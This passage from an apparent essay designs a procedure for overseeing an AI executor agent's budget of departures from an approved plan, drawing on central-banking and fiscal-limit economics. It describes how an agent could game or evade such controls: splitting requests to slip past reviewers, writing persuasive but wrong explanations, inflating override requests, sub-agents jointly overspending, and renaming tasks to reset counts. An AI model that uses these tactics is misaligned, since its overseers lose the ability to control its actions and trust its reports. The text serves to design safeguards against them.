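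Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are shown, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. A request to raise a cap looks more like a plan, because it is rare, involves a large amount and needs a judgement about the task as a whole. People may therefore review it more carefully than most requests. But they reject plans for many reasons, such as wanting a different design, so the 39 per cent shows that they read plans without showing that they notice the dangerous ones. Nobody seems to have measured how well people judge requests to raise a cap.

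The figures do suggest two precautions. By step 31, whoever has been approving the executor's commands may well have answered more than 50 requests, so a different person should decide about the cap. The executor also shouldn't be able to split a large request into small ones. Suppose it asks for 2 units six times instead of 12 units once. If the budget holder treated each small request like an ordinary command and refused 3 per cent of them, the chance that she would refuse at least one of the six is

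$$1 - 0.97^6 \approx 17\%,$$

compared with 39 per cent for a single request that she treated like a plan. These rates are borrowed and only illustrate the point. The remedy is simple: the first request should have to cover all the extra drift that the executor expects to need.

The 89 per cent figure doesn't carry over to an automated check that decides about the cap. Deleting a production database is recognisably dangerous, but whether to allow 12 more units of drift depends on what the migration is worth. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test on 52 real cases where the system had gone too far, the check missed 17 per cent. In those misses, it usually recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it, sometimes because the user had approved something similar before. A check with that weakness might treat one override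 as permission for the next.

### Capture

The most familiar objection to independent budget holders is that they don't stay independent. Regulators often come to share the industry's views, because they talk to it regularly and may want to work for it later. Economists call this capture. In the company, the budget holder may have lunch with the migration team, or need the goodwill of the team's manager for her next project.

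Some of this is avoidable. Her pay shouldn't depend on whether migrations finish, her appointment should outlast the current migration, and she shouldn't need the manager's support to be reappointed. A company with many such tasks can also rotate its budget holders so that none works with the same team for long, but they will then know less about each project and be easier to mislead.

Capture takes a different form if the budget holder is an AI system. A copy of the executor's model has no bonus at stake, but it is likely to make the same mistakes and accept the same excuses. A model from another developer would be safer, though models trained on similar data may still miss the same problems. The developer's interests also matter. Anthropic sells both the system that does the work and the check that approves it, and it advertises auto mode partly as a way for customers to get more done.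 However, it hired an outside firm, Apollo Research, to look for attacks that the check would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

A budget holder can also be too strict. If she is blamed for every broken report but gets no credit for a working database, it is safest for her to refuse everything. She then resembles the banker in Rogoff's model who ignores employment and does more harm than one who is too lenient. The company should therefore review her refusals as well as her approvals.

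### The executor's account

The executor's explanation will usually be the most detailed document the budget holder has, and it may well be persuasive even if it is wrong.

Anthropic dealt with this problem by hiding the system's explanations from its automated check, so that they couldn't lead it to a bad decision. The check receives the user's request and the commands the system is trying to run. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the check did worse on cases where the system had gone too far. But without those results, the check can't tell whether the system looked up or invented the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

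A budget holder could work in a similar way, but she needs more of the facts. She should start with the approved plan, the raw log, the count under the original rules, and an estimate of the remaining drift from a system other than the executor. She can form a provisional view from these before reading the executor's explanation. If the explanation changes her mind, she should be able to name the fact that changed it and check that fact with another source. For example, if the executor reports that the supplier is withdrawing the old database, she can call the supplier.

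This won't catch everything, because the log shows that the executor switched off a validation rule but not whether a more careful executor could have avoided it. To judge that, she needs someone outside the team who understands databases, and a small company may not have such a person.

### Delay

A budget holder who has to read logs and call suppliers will take longer to decide than a manager who already knows the project. At Fukushima the government had only hours to decide on the dose limit, so a thorough independent review would have come too late to be useful.

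For most migrations, a delay only costs money. Suppose each day of waiting costs the company 15, mainly in idle staff, and a review takes two days. The review then costs 30, which is small compared with the 360 that finishing is worth. But if the company moves one region at a time, finishing after step 31 is worth only about 22. The review would then cost more than the company could gain by granting the request, so it makes sense to refuse the request without a review.

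Waiting is also dangerous if the migration can't safely pause where it is, so the harness should use the reserve to bring the executor to a safe stopping point before the review begins.

The executor can avoid much of the delay by asking early. If a forecast at step 20 shows the total passing 100, the budget holder can study the request while the executor carries on with steps that need little drift. This gives her days to decide before the headroom runs out. She should also know what happens if she doesn't answer in time. If silence counts as consent, the manager can get the request approved by sending it when she is unlikely to reply before the deadline, such as on a Friday afternoon.

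## Costly amendment and overrides

An independent budget holder will sometimes refuse a request that the company badly needs her to grant. The company could let somebody senior overrule her, but if this is easy, managers will take every refusal to that person. Overruling her therefore has to be difficult or unpleasant, for example by requiring a difficult vote, a public explanation or a cut in somebody's bonus.

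### Overruling a strict budget holder

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), by the political economist Susanne Lohmann, analyzes the effects of making overrides costly. It starts with Rogoff's strict central banker, who keeps inflation low but offsets too little of each shock to employment, and lets the government overrule the banker at a cost.

The simplified model from the last section is enough to see how this works. Let $a$ be the inflation that would bring employment up to the level society wants, given what people already expect. If inflation is $\pi$, society's loss is

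$$\pi^2 + (\pi - a)^2,$$

which is smallest when $\pi = a/2$. A banker who gives employment half the weight that society does would choose $a/3$. By overruling her, the government would reduce society's loss by $2(a/2 - \pi)^2$, and it does so only if this is more than the cost. The table assumes a cost of 2.

| $a$ | Inflation society wants | Inflation the banker wants | Gain from overruling her choice | Inflation the banker sets |
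|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The banker follows her own judgement until $a$ reaches 6. Beyond that, she allows just enough extra inflation that overruling her isn't worth the cost. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, notes that the government therefore never has to overrule her or bear that cost. So a company can't judge its budget holder's firmness by counting overrides, because the count would be zero whether the holder gave way only in emergencies or every time.

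Suppose the company's director can overrule the budget holder. Finishing the bad plan after step 31 is worth 360 to the company, as worked out earlier, so the director will overrule a refusal unless his personal loss from doing so exceeds 360. After step 10, a loss above 94 is enough to deter him.

The amendment cost should also be low enough to let justified requests through. If a unit of drift costs 2.50 instead of 3, finishing the same plan is worth 135 after step 10 and 370 after step 31. After step 10, any amendment cost between 94 and 135 would therefore stop the bad plan and allow the good one. After step 31, it would have to lie between 360 and 370. This range is narrow because only 20 units of drift remain by then, and a difference of 0.50 per unit adds up to 10.

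Lohmann's arrangement suits the migration better if the company moves its customers one region at a time. Finishing after step 31 is then worth only about 22, so if overruling the budget holder costs 100, she can refuse without being overruled. But if the old database starts to fail, and leaving the last region on it would cost the company another 300, finishing is worth about 322 and she has to give way.

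Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that Lohmann's result depends on the government being able to set both the banker's preferences and the cost of an override precisely. They also doubt that anyone can define an emergency well enough. The UK Treasury, for example, may give the Bank of England instructions for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could interpret that phrase broadly.

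An alternative to setting a cost for overrides or declaring an emergency is a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. If the public doesn't know which members are strict, new members have a reason to vote strictly at first, because a reputation for strictness will be useful later. When a shock is large, responding to it is worth more than the reputation, so the committee responds mainly to large shocks. A company could try this with two budget holders, although the incentive disappears if it appoints them for a single migration.

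### Asking for as much as the company will accept

The cost of an override determines how often the company grants one. The company's gain from an override depends on what the executor asks for.

Coate (2014), in *Optimal Fiscal Limits*, studies a politician who needs voters' approval to exceed a spending limit. The politician proposes a single level of spending, and if voters reject it, he has to stay within the limit. Voters know by then how much spending they want, and they dislike overspending and underspending by the same amount equally.

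The same reasoning applies to an executor's cap if the value of the work rises gradually with the drift the company allows. Suppose the cap is 100, but the company has since learned that the best total would be 110. If it refuses the executor's request, the total stays at 100, which is 10 units too low. A total of 120 is 10 units too high, so the company likes it no less. In general, with a cap of $C$ and a preferred total of $P$, the company will accept anything up to

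$$P + (P - C) = 2P - C.$$

An executor that wants 130 units therefore asks for 120 and gets them. The company is exactly as well off as if it could not grant overrides.

An executor with a milder bias asks for the 115 units it prefers, 5 more than is best for the company. An unbiased one asks for 110. Coate concludes that the power to override benefits voters mainly because some politicians share their preferences. This is less reassuring for a company that uses the same AI model for every task, since its executors are all likely to have much the same bias.

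The power to override could even leave the company worse off. If the executor persuades the company that the best total is 115 when it is really 110, the company will accept up to 130, 20 units too many.

The executor can ask for more when refusing would leave the company worse off. In the all-or-nothing migration, it could get a total of up to 232 at step 31, which would take the company's entire gain of 360 from finishing. If three regions are already live, the company would accept only about 27 further units, for a total of 119. Dividing the work into useful parts therefore limits how much the executor can ask for and how tempted the company is to agree.

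Coate also asks where to set the limit if politicians can request overrides. If the politician is strongly biased and voters are equally likely to want more or less than they expect, the limit should be the amount they expect to want. The chance that the politician is biased doesn't affect the answer, because an unbiased one always ends up at the right amount. So a company that distrusts its executor shouldn't add a margin to the cap to avoid dealing with requests.

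### Limits on overrides and counter-offers

*Optimal fiscal limits with overrides* (Coate and Milton, 2019) shows that citizens can do better if the overrides a politician may propose are also limited. The company, for example, could keep its cap of 100 but never consider a request for a total above 115.

| Total the company would prefer | Strongly biased executor gets, without the limit | With the limit | Unbiased executor gets, without the limit | With the limit |
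|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 108 | 108 | 104 | 104 |
| 110 | 120 | 115 | 110 | 110 |
| 130 | 160 | 115 | 130 | 115 |

If the best total is 110, the biased executor now misses it by 5 units instead of 10. If the best total is 130, the limit halves the harm from a biased executor but makes an honest one stop 15 units short. The limit is therefore most useful when the company has little trust in the executor and large corrections are rare.

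Massachusetts has a limit of this kind on local property taxes. Wallin and Zabel explain that a town's tax revenue may normally grow by 2.5 per cent a year. Residents can vote for a larger increase, but revenue can't exceed 2.5 per cent of the assessed value of the town's property. If the property is assessed at $1 billion and this year's revenue limit is $20 million, the limit rises to $20.5 million next year, and voters may raise it to as much as $25 million.

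In Massachusetts an override also raises the town's limit permanently, so it works more like an amendment. Coate's two-period model supports carrying an increase forward. In the model, voters' needs this year help predict their needs next year, and voters do better if next year's limit equals this year's actual spending than if they fix both limits in advance. The benefit again comes from unbiased politicians. If an honest executor asks for 110 because the best total has risen to 110, 110 is a better cap than 100 for the next similar task. A strongly biased executor would leave a cap of 120, which is no better than 100.

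However, each politician in the model serves for only one period, so nobody asks for extra now in order to get a higher limit later. A company that uses the same executor repeatedly can't assume this, so it should leave the cap at 100 after an override and wait for a scheduled review before changing it.

A counter-offer seems an even better remedy. When the executor asks for 120, the budget holder could offer 110. The executor would accept, since the alternative is 100, and the company would get its best total. Coate says voters rarely have this option because only the politician is likely to know how to carry out a spending plan, and because it is unclear how anyone would choose between proposals if voters could make them too.

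A sole budget holder doesn't have to choose between rival proposals, but she may still lack the executor's knowledge. If the migration needs 112 units and she offers 110, the company will incur 10 more units of drift and still have no new database. She should therefore ask a separate system for the smallest total that would finish the work, and base her offer on that. If the executor asked for 232 and she correctly offered 112, she would save the company the whole 360. When she has no reliable estimate, a limit on overrides is safer because she can set it before step 1 without knowing what the executor will need.

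Piguillem and Riboni (2020), in *Fiscal Rules as Bargaining Chips*, are more optimistic about limits that parties can agree to exceed. In their model, two parties alternate in government and want to spend money on different things. The governing party needs the opposition's consent to exceed the limit, and gets it by spending more on what the opposition wants. Each party therefore expects a share of the spending when it is out of power, which gives it less reason to borrow and spend while in office. Under the conditions they study, debt grows more slowly than it would with no limit. They also find that the parties are better off with a negotiable limit than with a strict requirement to balance the budget.

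The company could apply this idea by requiring the billing team's consent for any drift that affects its system. The migration team might have to offer two weeks of an engineer's time in return, to repair the billing reports. But the parties in the model show restraint because they expect to change places. Teams that sometimes request drift and sometimes suffer from it might show the same restraint. An executor never suffers from drift, so the bargaining has to take place between the teams.

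### Exceptions that people expect

Even if the company could set the cost of an override correctly, it might not get the result it wants. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, showed this for governments that fix their exchange rate but can devalue at a political cost.

In his model, workers agree on wages before they know whether the government will devalue. If they expect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to offset the price rises it would bring. If the government then keeps the exchange rate fixed, unemployment is high because labour has become too expensive. Workers' expectation of a devaluation can therefore help cause one, because devaluing may now be worth the political damage when it otherwise wouldn't have been.

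The table comes from one of Obstfeld's numerical examples. The loss is the percentage by which shocks to the economy would have to grow to do the same harm under a government that could commit itself perfectly.

| | Chance of devaluation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently fixed exchange rate | 0% | 216% |
| Devaluation allowed at a cost, workers expect it to be rare | 13.5% | 190% |
| Same cost, workers expect it to be common | 44.6% | 265% |

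The last two rows have the same political cost, but the option to devalue can leave the country better or worse off than a permanently fixed rate would, depending on the government's luck. Another of Obstfeld's examples has three possible outcomes, two of them far worse than a fixed rate. These examples are illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often the bad outcome would occur in practice. He also found a case with only one outcome, in which the government had little to gain from surprising people and was fairly reluctant to accommodate them.

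The same thing could happen in the migration. Suppose overruling the budget holder costs the equivalent of 400, which is more than the 360 that finishing is worth after step 31. If everybody expects the cap to hold, the technicians keep the old database in good order, and the director lets a refusal stand. If everybody expects an override, the technicians stop maintaining the old database because they think the company will soon abandon it. Stopping the migration would then cost another 100 in repairs, which raises the value of finishing to 460, so the director overrules the budget holder as expected.

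Raising the cost above 460 would remove this problem but would also block more of the justified requests. A cheaper solution is to forbid anyone to neglect or retire the old database before step 40, so that stopping costs the same whatever people expect. Where the company can't prevent such preparations, Obstfeld's results support a stricter policy. He suggests that making exceptions prohibitively expensive might be best if there is a substantial risk of the bad outcome.

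In his analysis, the penalty also has to fall on the person who makes the exception, as a pay cut would, because a loss to society alone wouldn't make a government follow the rule that is best in advance. In the company, a fine taken from the migration budget would probably do little to deter the director.

### Germany's debt brake

A supermajority requirement makes a limit harder to loosen because it takes more votes than an ordinary decision. Germany wrote its debt brake into the constitution in 2009. The rule limited the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the economic cycle, to 0.35 per cent of national output a year, and eventually barred the states from running any such deficit. It caps annual borrowing rather than a cumulative total, but it is a good test of a supermajority. Changing the constitution takes two-thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag, the elected parliament,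 and the Bundesrat, which represents the states.

Suspending the rule in an emergency was easier, because it took only a majority of the Bundestag's members. In 2021 the government used this route to keep €60 billion of borrowing that it had not needed for the pandemic, and moved it to a climate fund. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled the budget law behind the transfer unconstitutional in November 2023. The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations awards the ruling a prize for protecting later generations' freedom to decide their own budgets (*On the Judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court of 15 November 2023*, 2025). The judgment made the supermajority more important, since the government could no longer save emergency borrowing for later.

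A year later the governing coalition broke up over the budget. The Christian Democrats won the election of February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake. They then agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it, mainly to pay for defence and infrastructure. They also needed the Greens' votes, but the three parties had just lost their two-thirds majority.

| | Outgoing Bundestag | New Bundestag |
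|---|---|---|
| Members | 733 | 630 |
| Votes needed for two-thirds | 489 | 420 |
| Members from the three parties | 520 | 413 |

They therefore recalled the outgoing Bundestag, which passed the amendment in March, a week before the new one met. This was legal, because the old parliament keeps its powers until the new one convenes. Dullien (2026), in *Reform der Schuldenbremse*, lists the changes:

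- The states may now run a deficit of 0.35 per cent of national output between them, which doubles the total allowance to 0.7 per cent.
- Germany may borrow €500 billion over 12 years for infrastructure and climate protection, outside the debt brake.
- Defence spending above 1 per cent of national output no longer counts, however much the government borrows for it.

The supermajority requirement prevented any general relaxation for more than 15 years, although parliament approved a separate €100 billion fund for the armed forces in 2022. It also gave the Greens bargaining power, much as Piguillem and Riboni describe. The Greens obtained €100 billion of the new fund for climate spending and got the defence exemption extended to areas such as civil protection and aid for countries under attack.

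But the parties that wanted the change could choose which parliament would vote on it. A company that requires two of three budget holders to agree would have the same weakness if the manager could submit her request just before one of them left. To avoid this, the company can name the decision-makers before step 1 and require their successors to confirm any amendment before it takes effect. An urgent override couldn't wait that long, but it would apply only to the current migration.

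The supermajority requirement may also partly explain the amendment's breadth. A vote takes the same political effort whether it allows €50 billion or an unlimited amount, and the three parties knew they might not have another chance for years, so they had good reason to ask for everything they might ever need. Similarly, if a company requires the same signatures for an increase of 5 units as for one of 50, a manager who can get them will ask for 50. A company should therefore make large increases harder to approve than small ones.

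There was a strong case for some of the loosening, because Russia was at war with Ukraine and European governments had begun to doubt that the United States would defend them. In *Wie die Schuldenbremse weiterentwickelt werden könnte* (2025), the Bundesbank accepts that extensive extra borrowing is understandable for a time, but is concerned about the longer-term effect of leaving defence borrowing unlimited. An exemption with a set amount and an expiry date would have met the urgent need without that longer-term risk.

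The federal government is now borrowing much more. Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2025) reports that net borrowing in the core budget was €33 billion in 2024 and is planned to reach €126 billion in 2029, including defence. Das Parlament reports that the Bundestag approved €181.5 billion of new debt for 2026, including borrowing through special funds. Dullien observes that only the adjustment for the economic cycle and the emergency clause remain of the old debt brake.

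The government has appointed an expert commission that may propose further changes. According to IMK (2025), it is supposed to find a way to allow more investment permanently while keeping public finances sustainable. Any constitutional amendment it proposes will need 420 votes in the new Bundestag, seven more than the three parties had after the election. Removing the exemptions would now take the same number of votes, so a simple majority couldn't restore the old limit if unlimited defence borrowing proved to be a mistake.

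Lohmann recommends building a weak point into an institution, like a machine part designed to break first under stress to protect the rest. Germany's emergency clause suited a sudden shock like the pandemic, but not a need for more defence spending that could last for decades, and so that need created pressure to amend the constitution. In the company, an override for one migration should be easier to obtain than an amendment to the cap. Otherwise a manager with one urgent case has a reason to change the rule for every later migration.

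### Publicity as a cost

A company can also discourage people from loosening a limit by requiring those who do it to explain themselves in public. Lohmann calls the resulting penalty an audience cost, and argues that it depends on who is watching. Voters can remove a government, but most can't tell a justified exception from a broken promise, and the experts who can are usually too few to do a politician much harm.

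Lohmann's example is the Bundesbank, which announced yearly targets for the growth of the money supply from 1973 and regularly missed them. It explained each miss to specialists who understood the reasons, and its reputation didn't suffer. Voters paid little attention to the targets but would have punished a government that let inflation get out of control. Lohmann thinks commitments like this work best when experts judge the excuses and a larger public is ready to punish the worst failures.

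California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses publicity in this way. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation. But nobody has to approve the justification, and the developer may publish it after the change has taken effect. The law also covers only this framework, so it may not apply to a voluntary promise in another document.

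Anthropic's safety policy illustrates how little publicity alone may achieve. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The condition is defensible, since a pause does less good if a less careful rival carries on. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition when it made the pledge, and the condition frees it from pausing just when a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic made the change despite criticism from specialists.

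OpenAI did the opposite in September 2026. It shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI held to its standard when the release was only weeks away and lowering the standard was most tempting. It is hard to say how much publicity influenced the decision. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models and might release the new one later, so it gave up less by holding to the standard than the company would by abandoning a nearly finished migration.

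These commitments all set thresholds for whether a model or its safeguards are good enough at a particular time. None is a cumulative cap, because nobody adds up small shortfalls across releases. They are relevant here only as evidence of how developers treat a public promise when keeping it becomes burdensome, and two companies' decisions are too few to establish a pattern.

Obstfeld's argument implies a drawback to publicizing overrides of a cap on drift. Announcing every override may embarrass the director, but it also shows planners that the company makes exceptions, so the stated reason matters a lot. If the company says it allowed 12 more units because the supplier withdrew the old database, a planner learns that it needs a similar event to get an override. If the company says only that the migration was nearly finished, every planner can expect the same treatment.

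## A procedure for changing an executor's cap during a task

The company has to write all this down before step 1 as rules that software can enforce. Existing agent software can do much of the counting, though most of it counts tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes), tool calls or money. Very little of it covers changing a budget during a task.

### What agent software can count

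Agents overrun even these simple budgets. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed overruns from 21 open-source projects. In a wider catalogue of 110 reports, which includes requests for missing features, 27 involved agents repeatedly retrying the same thing, and 11 involved work handed to several sub-agents at once. Khan searched specifically for problems, so the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Two raters agreed only moderately on the causes.

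Sub-agents can break a cap even when each one checks it. Suppose two of them read that the migration has 8 units of headroom, and each starts a change worth 6. Each change fits alone, but together they use 12 units. When Khan recreated this race with money, a naive counter overspent in all 30 runs. Three safer designs, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never overspent.

*Agent Contracts* (2026) uses an outside monitor that halts the agent once it exceeds its limit, but a call's token use isn't known until the call ends, so the last call can still overshoot. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) reserves the most an action could use before it starts, then corrects the figure afterwards. If a crash leaves it unclear how much the action used, the software counts the maximum as used.

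Agent libOS runs AI agents much as an operating system runs programs. If an agent starts a sub-agent, which starts another, an action by the last one counts against all three budgets. A copy restarted from a saved state must draw its budget from its current parent instead of getting a fresh one. Zhang also keeps budgets separate from permissions, which would be sensible for drift. Having 8 units of headroom shouldn't by itself allow the executor to change the billing system.

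*L3M* (2026) treats a sub-agent's budget as a loan from its parent, which can't lend more than it has left. *Concordat* (2026) splits budgets in a similar way, but an early version let a parent increase its own budget by allocating a negative amount to a sub-agent. A drift counter has to allow negative amounts, because undoing a departure subtracts units, but it should accept them only after a separate system has confirmed that the departure has been undone.

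*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes the closest thing to a cap on drift. The budget adds up the effects of many agents across workflows and customers, and blocks even permitted actions that would take the total over the limit. Switching off a validation rule is drift here, but it would probably count for little toward that limit because it is easy to reverse. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that "goal drift" covers at least two failures with different remedies. This is early work because its agents completed none of their tasks, but it adds to the doubt about whether one unit can measure all drift.

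Most designers fix the budget before the work starts. In *RATION* (2026), a language model reads the user's request and sets limits for single actions and for the whole task. *BAMAS* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the budget to choose which models will do the work and how to arrange them, but has no procedure for changing the budget later. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) checks before the first model call that all the allowances fit within the total, and makes retries draw on the same pool. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, does specify who decides on requests. The human always decides, and an agent can't approve a request from its own sub-agent.

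### How well agents forecast their budgets

An executor that could forecast its own needs could ask for a higher cap early. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models make such forecasts. It recorded each model working without a budget limit, then replayed the run to the same model turn by turn. At each turn, the model had to give a range for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible.

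Success at the task correlated only weakly with forecasting accuracy (about 0.35). In a search task, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's predicted ranges contained the true figure more often (36.5 per cent of the time, against 23.1 per cent for Opus). All five models were too optimistic in all four test environments. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Developers have since released stronger models, but the weak correlation is a reason not to assume that these models forecast better.

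The forecasts were still useful, since stopping a run as soon as the model classified it as impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, though it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In a simulated warehouse, simple extrapolation often forecast spending about as well as the models did. In the migration, extrapolating from the 30 units used in the first ten steps would give 120 for all forty, fairly close to the true 112. A company should probably compute this figure alongside any more sophisticated forecast.

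Training can make agents keep to a budget more often. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues trained two small models on tasks with limits on tokens, tool calls or steps, and told them at every turn how much of the budget was left (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, 2026). Penalising any overrun, even in a successful run, generally produced the best compliance but led to fewer successes. No method worked every time, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff".

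The total budget in these experiments stays the same throughout each task, and Lamb and colleagues leave revising budgets during execution to future work, so it is unclear how an agent trained this way would behave once it learned that budgets sometimes rise. Their method also relies on exact counts, whereas somebody has to judge drift. If a company trained an executor the same way on drift, the executor might learn to depart from the plan in ways that the counter misses.

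### The proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal that combines parts of this software with the arrangements from the last three sections. Its numbers suit only this migration.

1. Before step 1, the company opens one drift account for the migration, tied to the approved plan and the two databases. The harness charges every departure to it, including those made by sub-agents or after a restart. It counts drift when the executor commits to it, and sets aside the most that a step could add before the step begins.

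2. After steps 10, 20 and 30, a system other than the executor forecasts the final total as a range. If the whole range is above the cap, the executor must ask for more headroom or stop. While it waits, it does only work that it can easily undo.

3. The harness always keeps enough headroom for a safe stop. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) does something similar for computing budgets by ordering the agent to finish when nine-tenths of the budget is gone. Holding back a fixed tenth would work badly here. It would be 10 units, when a safe stop takes 2 before the switch-over and 15 in the middle of it.

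4. A request states the count under the original rules, all the extra units that the executor expects to need, and the new fact that justifies them. It also gives the smallest total that would finish the work, the cost of stopping now, and a list of departures that the executor could undo. The recovery system in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* could help with the list, since it records what the agent has changed since the drift began. A separate system checks the figures.

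5. A budget holder from outside the delivery team decides. She asks whether the company would have approved the whole plan if it had known what it knows now, and can grant the request, refuse it or offer fewer units. If she doesn't answer in time, the answer is no.

6. Each override specifies which departures it covers, how many units it allows and the step at which it ends. Unused units lapse. Agent libOS already treats some permissions this way: a person's approval to send out sensitive data covers one exact message, has a deadline and works only once.

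7. Overrides may add up to no more than 15 units over the whole migration. Going further takes the agreement of both the budget holder and the company's director, who loses part of his bonus if he agrees.

8. The company reviews the cap itself after steps 10 and 20, using the measured cost of drift so far. The reviewer moves the cap half of the way towards the new estimate, whether that is up or down. Later evidence changes the cap only for future migrations.

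### Four ways to run the migration

The table compares this procedure with three simpler ones. Under an always-raised cap, the manager grants every request. Under a hard cap, nobody can change the limit, and the company stops after step 31 if the rest of the work won't fit within it. With costly amendment, the director can overrule the limit at step 31, at a personal cost he values at 400. The figures are the company's gain or loss from one migration, before subtracting the cost of running the procedure.

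| | Always raised | Hard cap | Costly amendment | Combined procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan needs 80 units | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Plan needs 112 | −36 | −396 | −396 | −130, or 6 with a smaller plan |
| Plan needs 160 | −180 | −396 | −396 | −130 |
| Plan needs 112, but a unit costs only 2.50 | 20 | −350 | −350 | 20 |
| Old database fails at step 31 | −36 | −606 | −36 | −36 |

When a plan needs 112 units, the combined procedure shows this at step 10 and stops the plan at a loss of 130, unless there is a route that needs fewer units. The budget holder sees all 18 units that the new customer numbers would add before that change takes effect. If the executor can instead repair only the clashing numbers for 4 units, the plan needs 98 and the company gains 6.

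Always raising the cap looks good in most rows of the table, and does clearly worse than the combined procedure only when the plan runs far over or when the company would have missed a smaller plan. But the table treats the plan as fixed, and always raising the cap encourages planners to submit bad plans.

Take the earlier mix, in which half of the possible plans need 80 units and half need 112. Always raising the cap earns 12 per plan. Suppose the combined procedure costs 5 for each migration and wrongly stops 4 per cent of the good plans after step 10. If planners still submit a share $q$ of the bad plans, and none of these has a cheaper route, the average is

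$$30 - 65q - 3.8 - 2.5(1+q) = 23.7 - 67.5q.$$

This is better than 12 if $q$ is below about 17 per cent, whereas a hard cap is better than 12 only if $q$ is below 9 per cent. If half of the submitted bad plans turn out to have a cheaper route like the one above, the threshold for the combined procedure rises to about 35 per cent. Costly amendment does no better than a hard cap on this mix, since the director won't pay 400 for something worth 360.

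So the procedure isn't much help to a company whose planners mostly make honest mistakes. If they submitted every bad plan and no cheaper routes existed, the company would lose an average of 44 per plan.

The result is much better if the company moves its customers one region at a time. After step 10 the first region is live and worth 112.50. Stopping the bad plan there loses 17.50, while finishing it would lose 36. Even if planners submitted every bad plan, the combined procedure would then earn about 15 per plan, compared with 12 for always raising the cap. The manager would also have no reason to resist stopping there, because the remaining three regions would cost more than they are worth.

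### Renaming or splitting the task

A manager who can't raise the cap might try to reset the count by opening a new task. After step 31, she could close the migration and open a "customer data consolidation" with nine steps and a new cap of 100. The drift account should prevent this because it is tied to the databases and the plan, so any new task that changes the same records inherits the 92 units until the budget holder rules that it is a different task.

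This rule will also hold up legitimate tasks. If the finance team needs to update tax rates in the old database that week, its task will start at 92 units too, and the budget holder will have to release it. Software can detect that two tasks touch the same records, but a person has to judge whether they serve the same purpose. A manager could also move the remaining work to a system outside the harness. The company can prevent that only by controlling who has access to the databases.

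The manager could instead split the migration before it starts, by registering four regional migrations with a cap of 100 each. The company should welcome the split, because stopping would waste less work, but the four caps must still add up to 100. Each region could start with 25 units and pass any unused units to the next. If the first region used 30, the other three would share the remaining 70. The company would know by step 10 that it had a problem, and would already have one working region.

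### A real emergency

Suppose a good plan has used 62 of its expected 80 units after step 31, when the old database starts to fail. The executor now has to move the remaining customers in a hurry, which will take 50 units instead of 18 and bring the total to 112. If those customers stayed on the old database, the company would lose another 300 units.

The executor has 38 units of headroom, so it can start at once while the budget holder calls the people who run the old database. If they confirm the failure, she can easily answer the whole-plan question. Moving away from a database that was going to fail would have been worth 750 to the company, so a plan with 112 units of drift would have been worth 264. She then grants 12 units for the remaining nine steps. She leaves the cap at 100 because the failure gives her no information about how much drift the next migration should have.

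The procedure works less well if the emergency arrives when the executor has few units left. If it has already used 92, it might have only enough to stop safely, and customers would then wait on a failing database until somebody answered. The company should name a deputy who can answer within an hour or so. It could also agree before step 1 that the executor may use up to 5 of the 15 override units immediately if the monitoring system, which the executor can't edit, reports that the old database is down.

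A larger emergency could require more than 15 extra units. The director and the budget holder can still approve them together, and a smaller bonus should matter little to the director if customers are losing service. If it does matter to him, the company has set the penalty too high.

### A cap set too low

Suppose again that a unit of drift costs 2.50, so the right cap is 120, and that the plan needs 112 units. At step 10 the forecast might give a range of 106 to 118, entirely above the cap of 100. But at the scheduled review, the reviewer discovers the lower cost and raises the cap halfway to 120, to 110. The cap now falls within the range, so the executor carries on. At step 20 the evidence still supports a cap of 120, and the reviewer raises the cap to 115. The migration finishes at 112 units without an override.

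Had the same evidence appeared only at step 31, the budget holder could still have granted the last 12 units as an override.

The reviewer's caution can end a worthwhile plan when the cap is far too low. If a unit costs only 2, the right cap is 150. After step 10 the reviewer would raise the cap to 125, and overrides could take the total to 140. The company would still stop a plan that needs 145 and lose 100, although finishing it would have earned 10. A bolder reviewer would save this plan but would also raise the cap further when early results are misleading.

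### Delay and abandoned work

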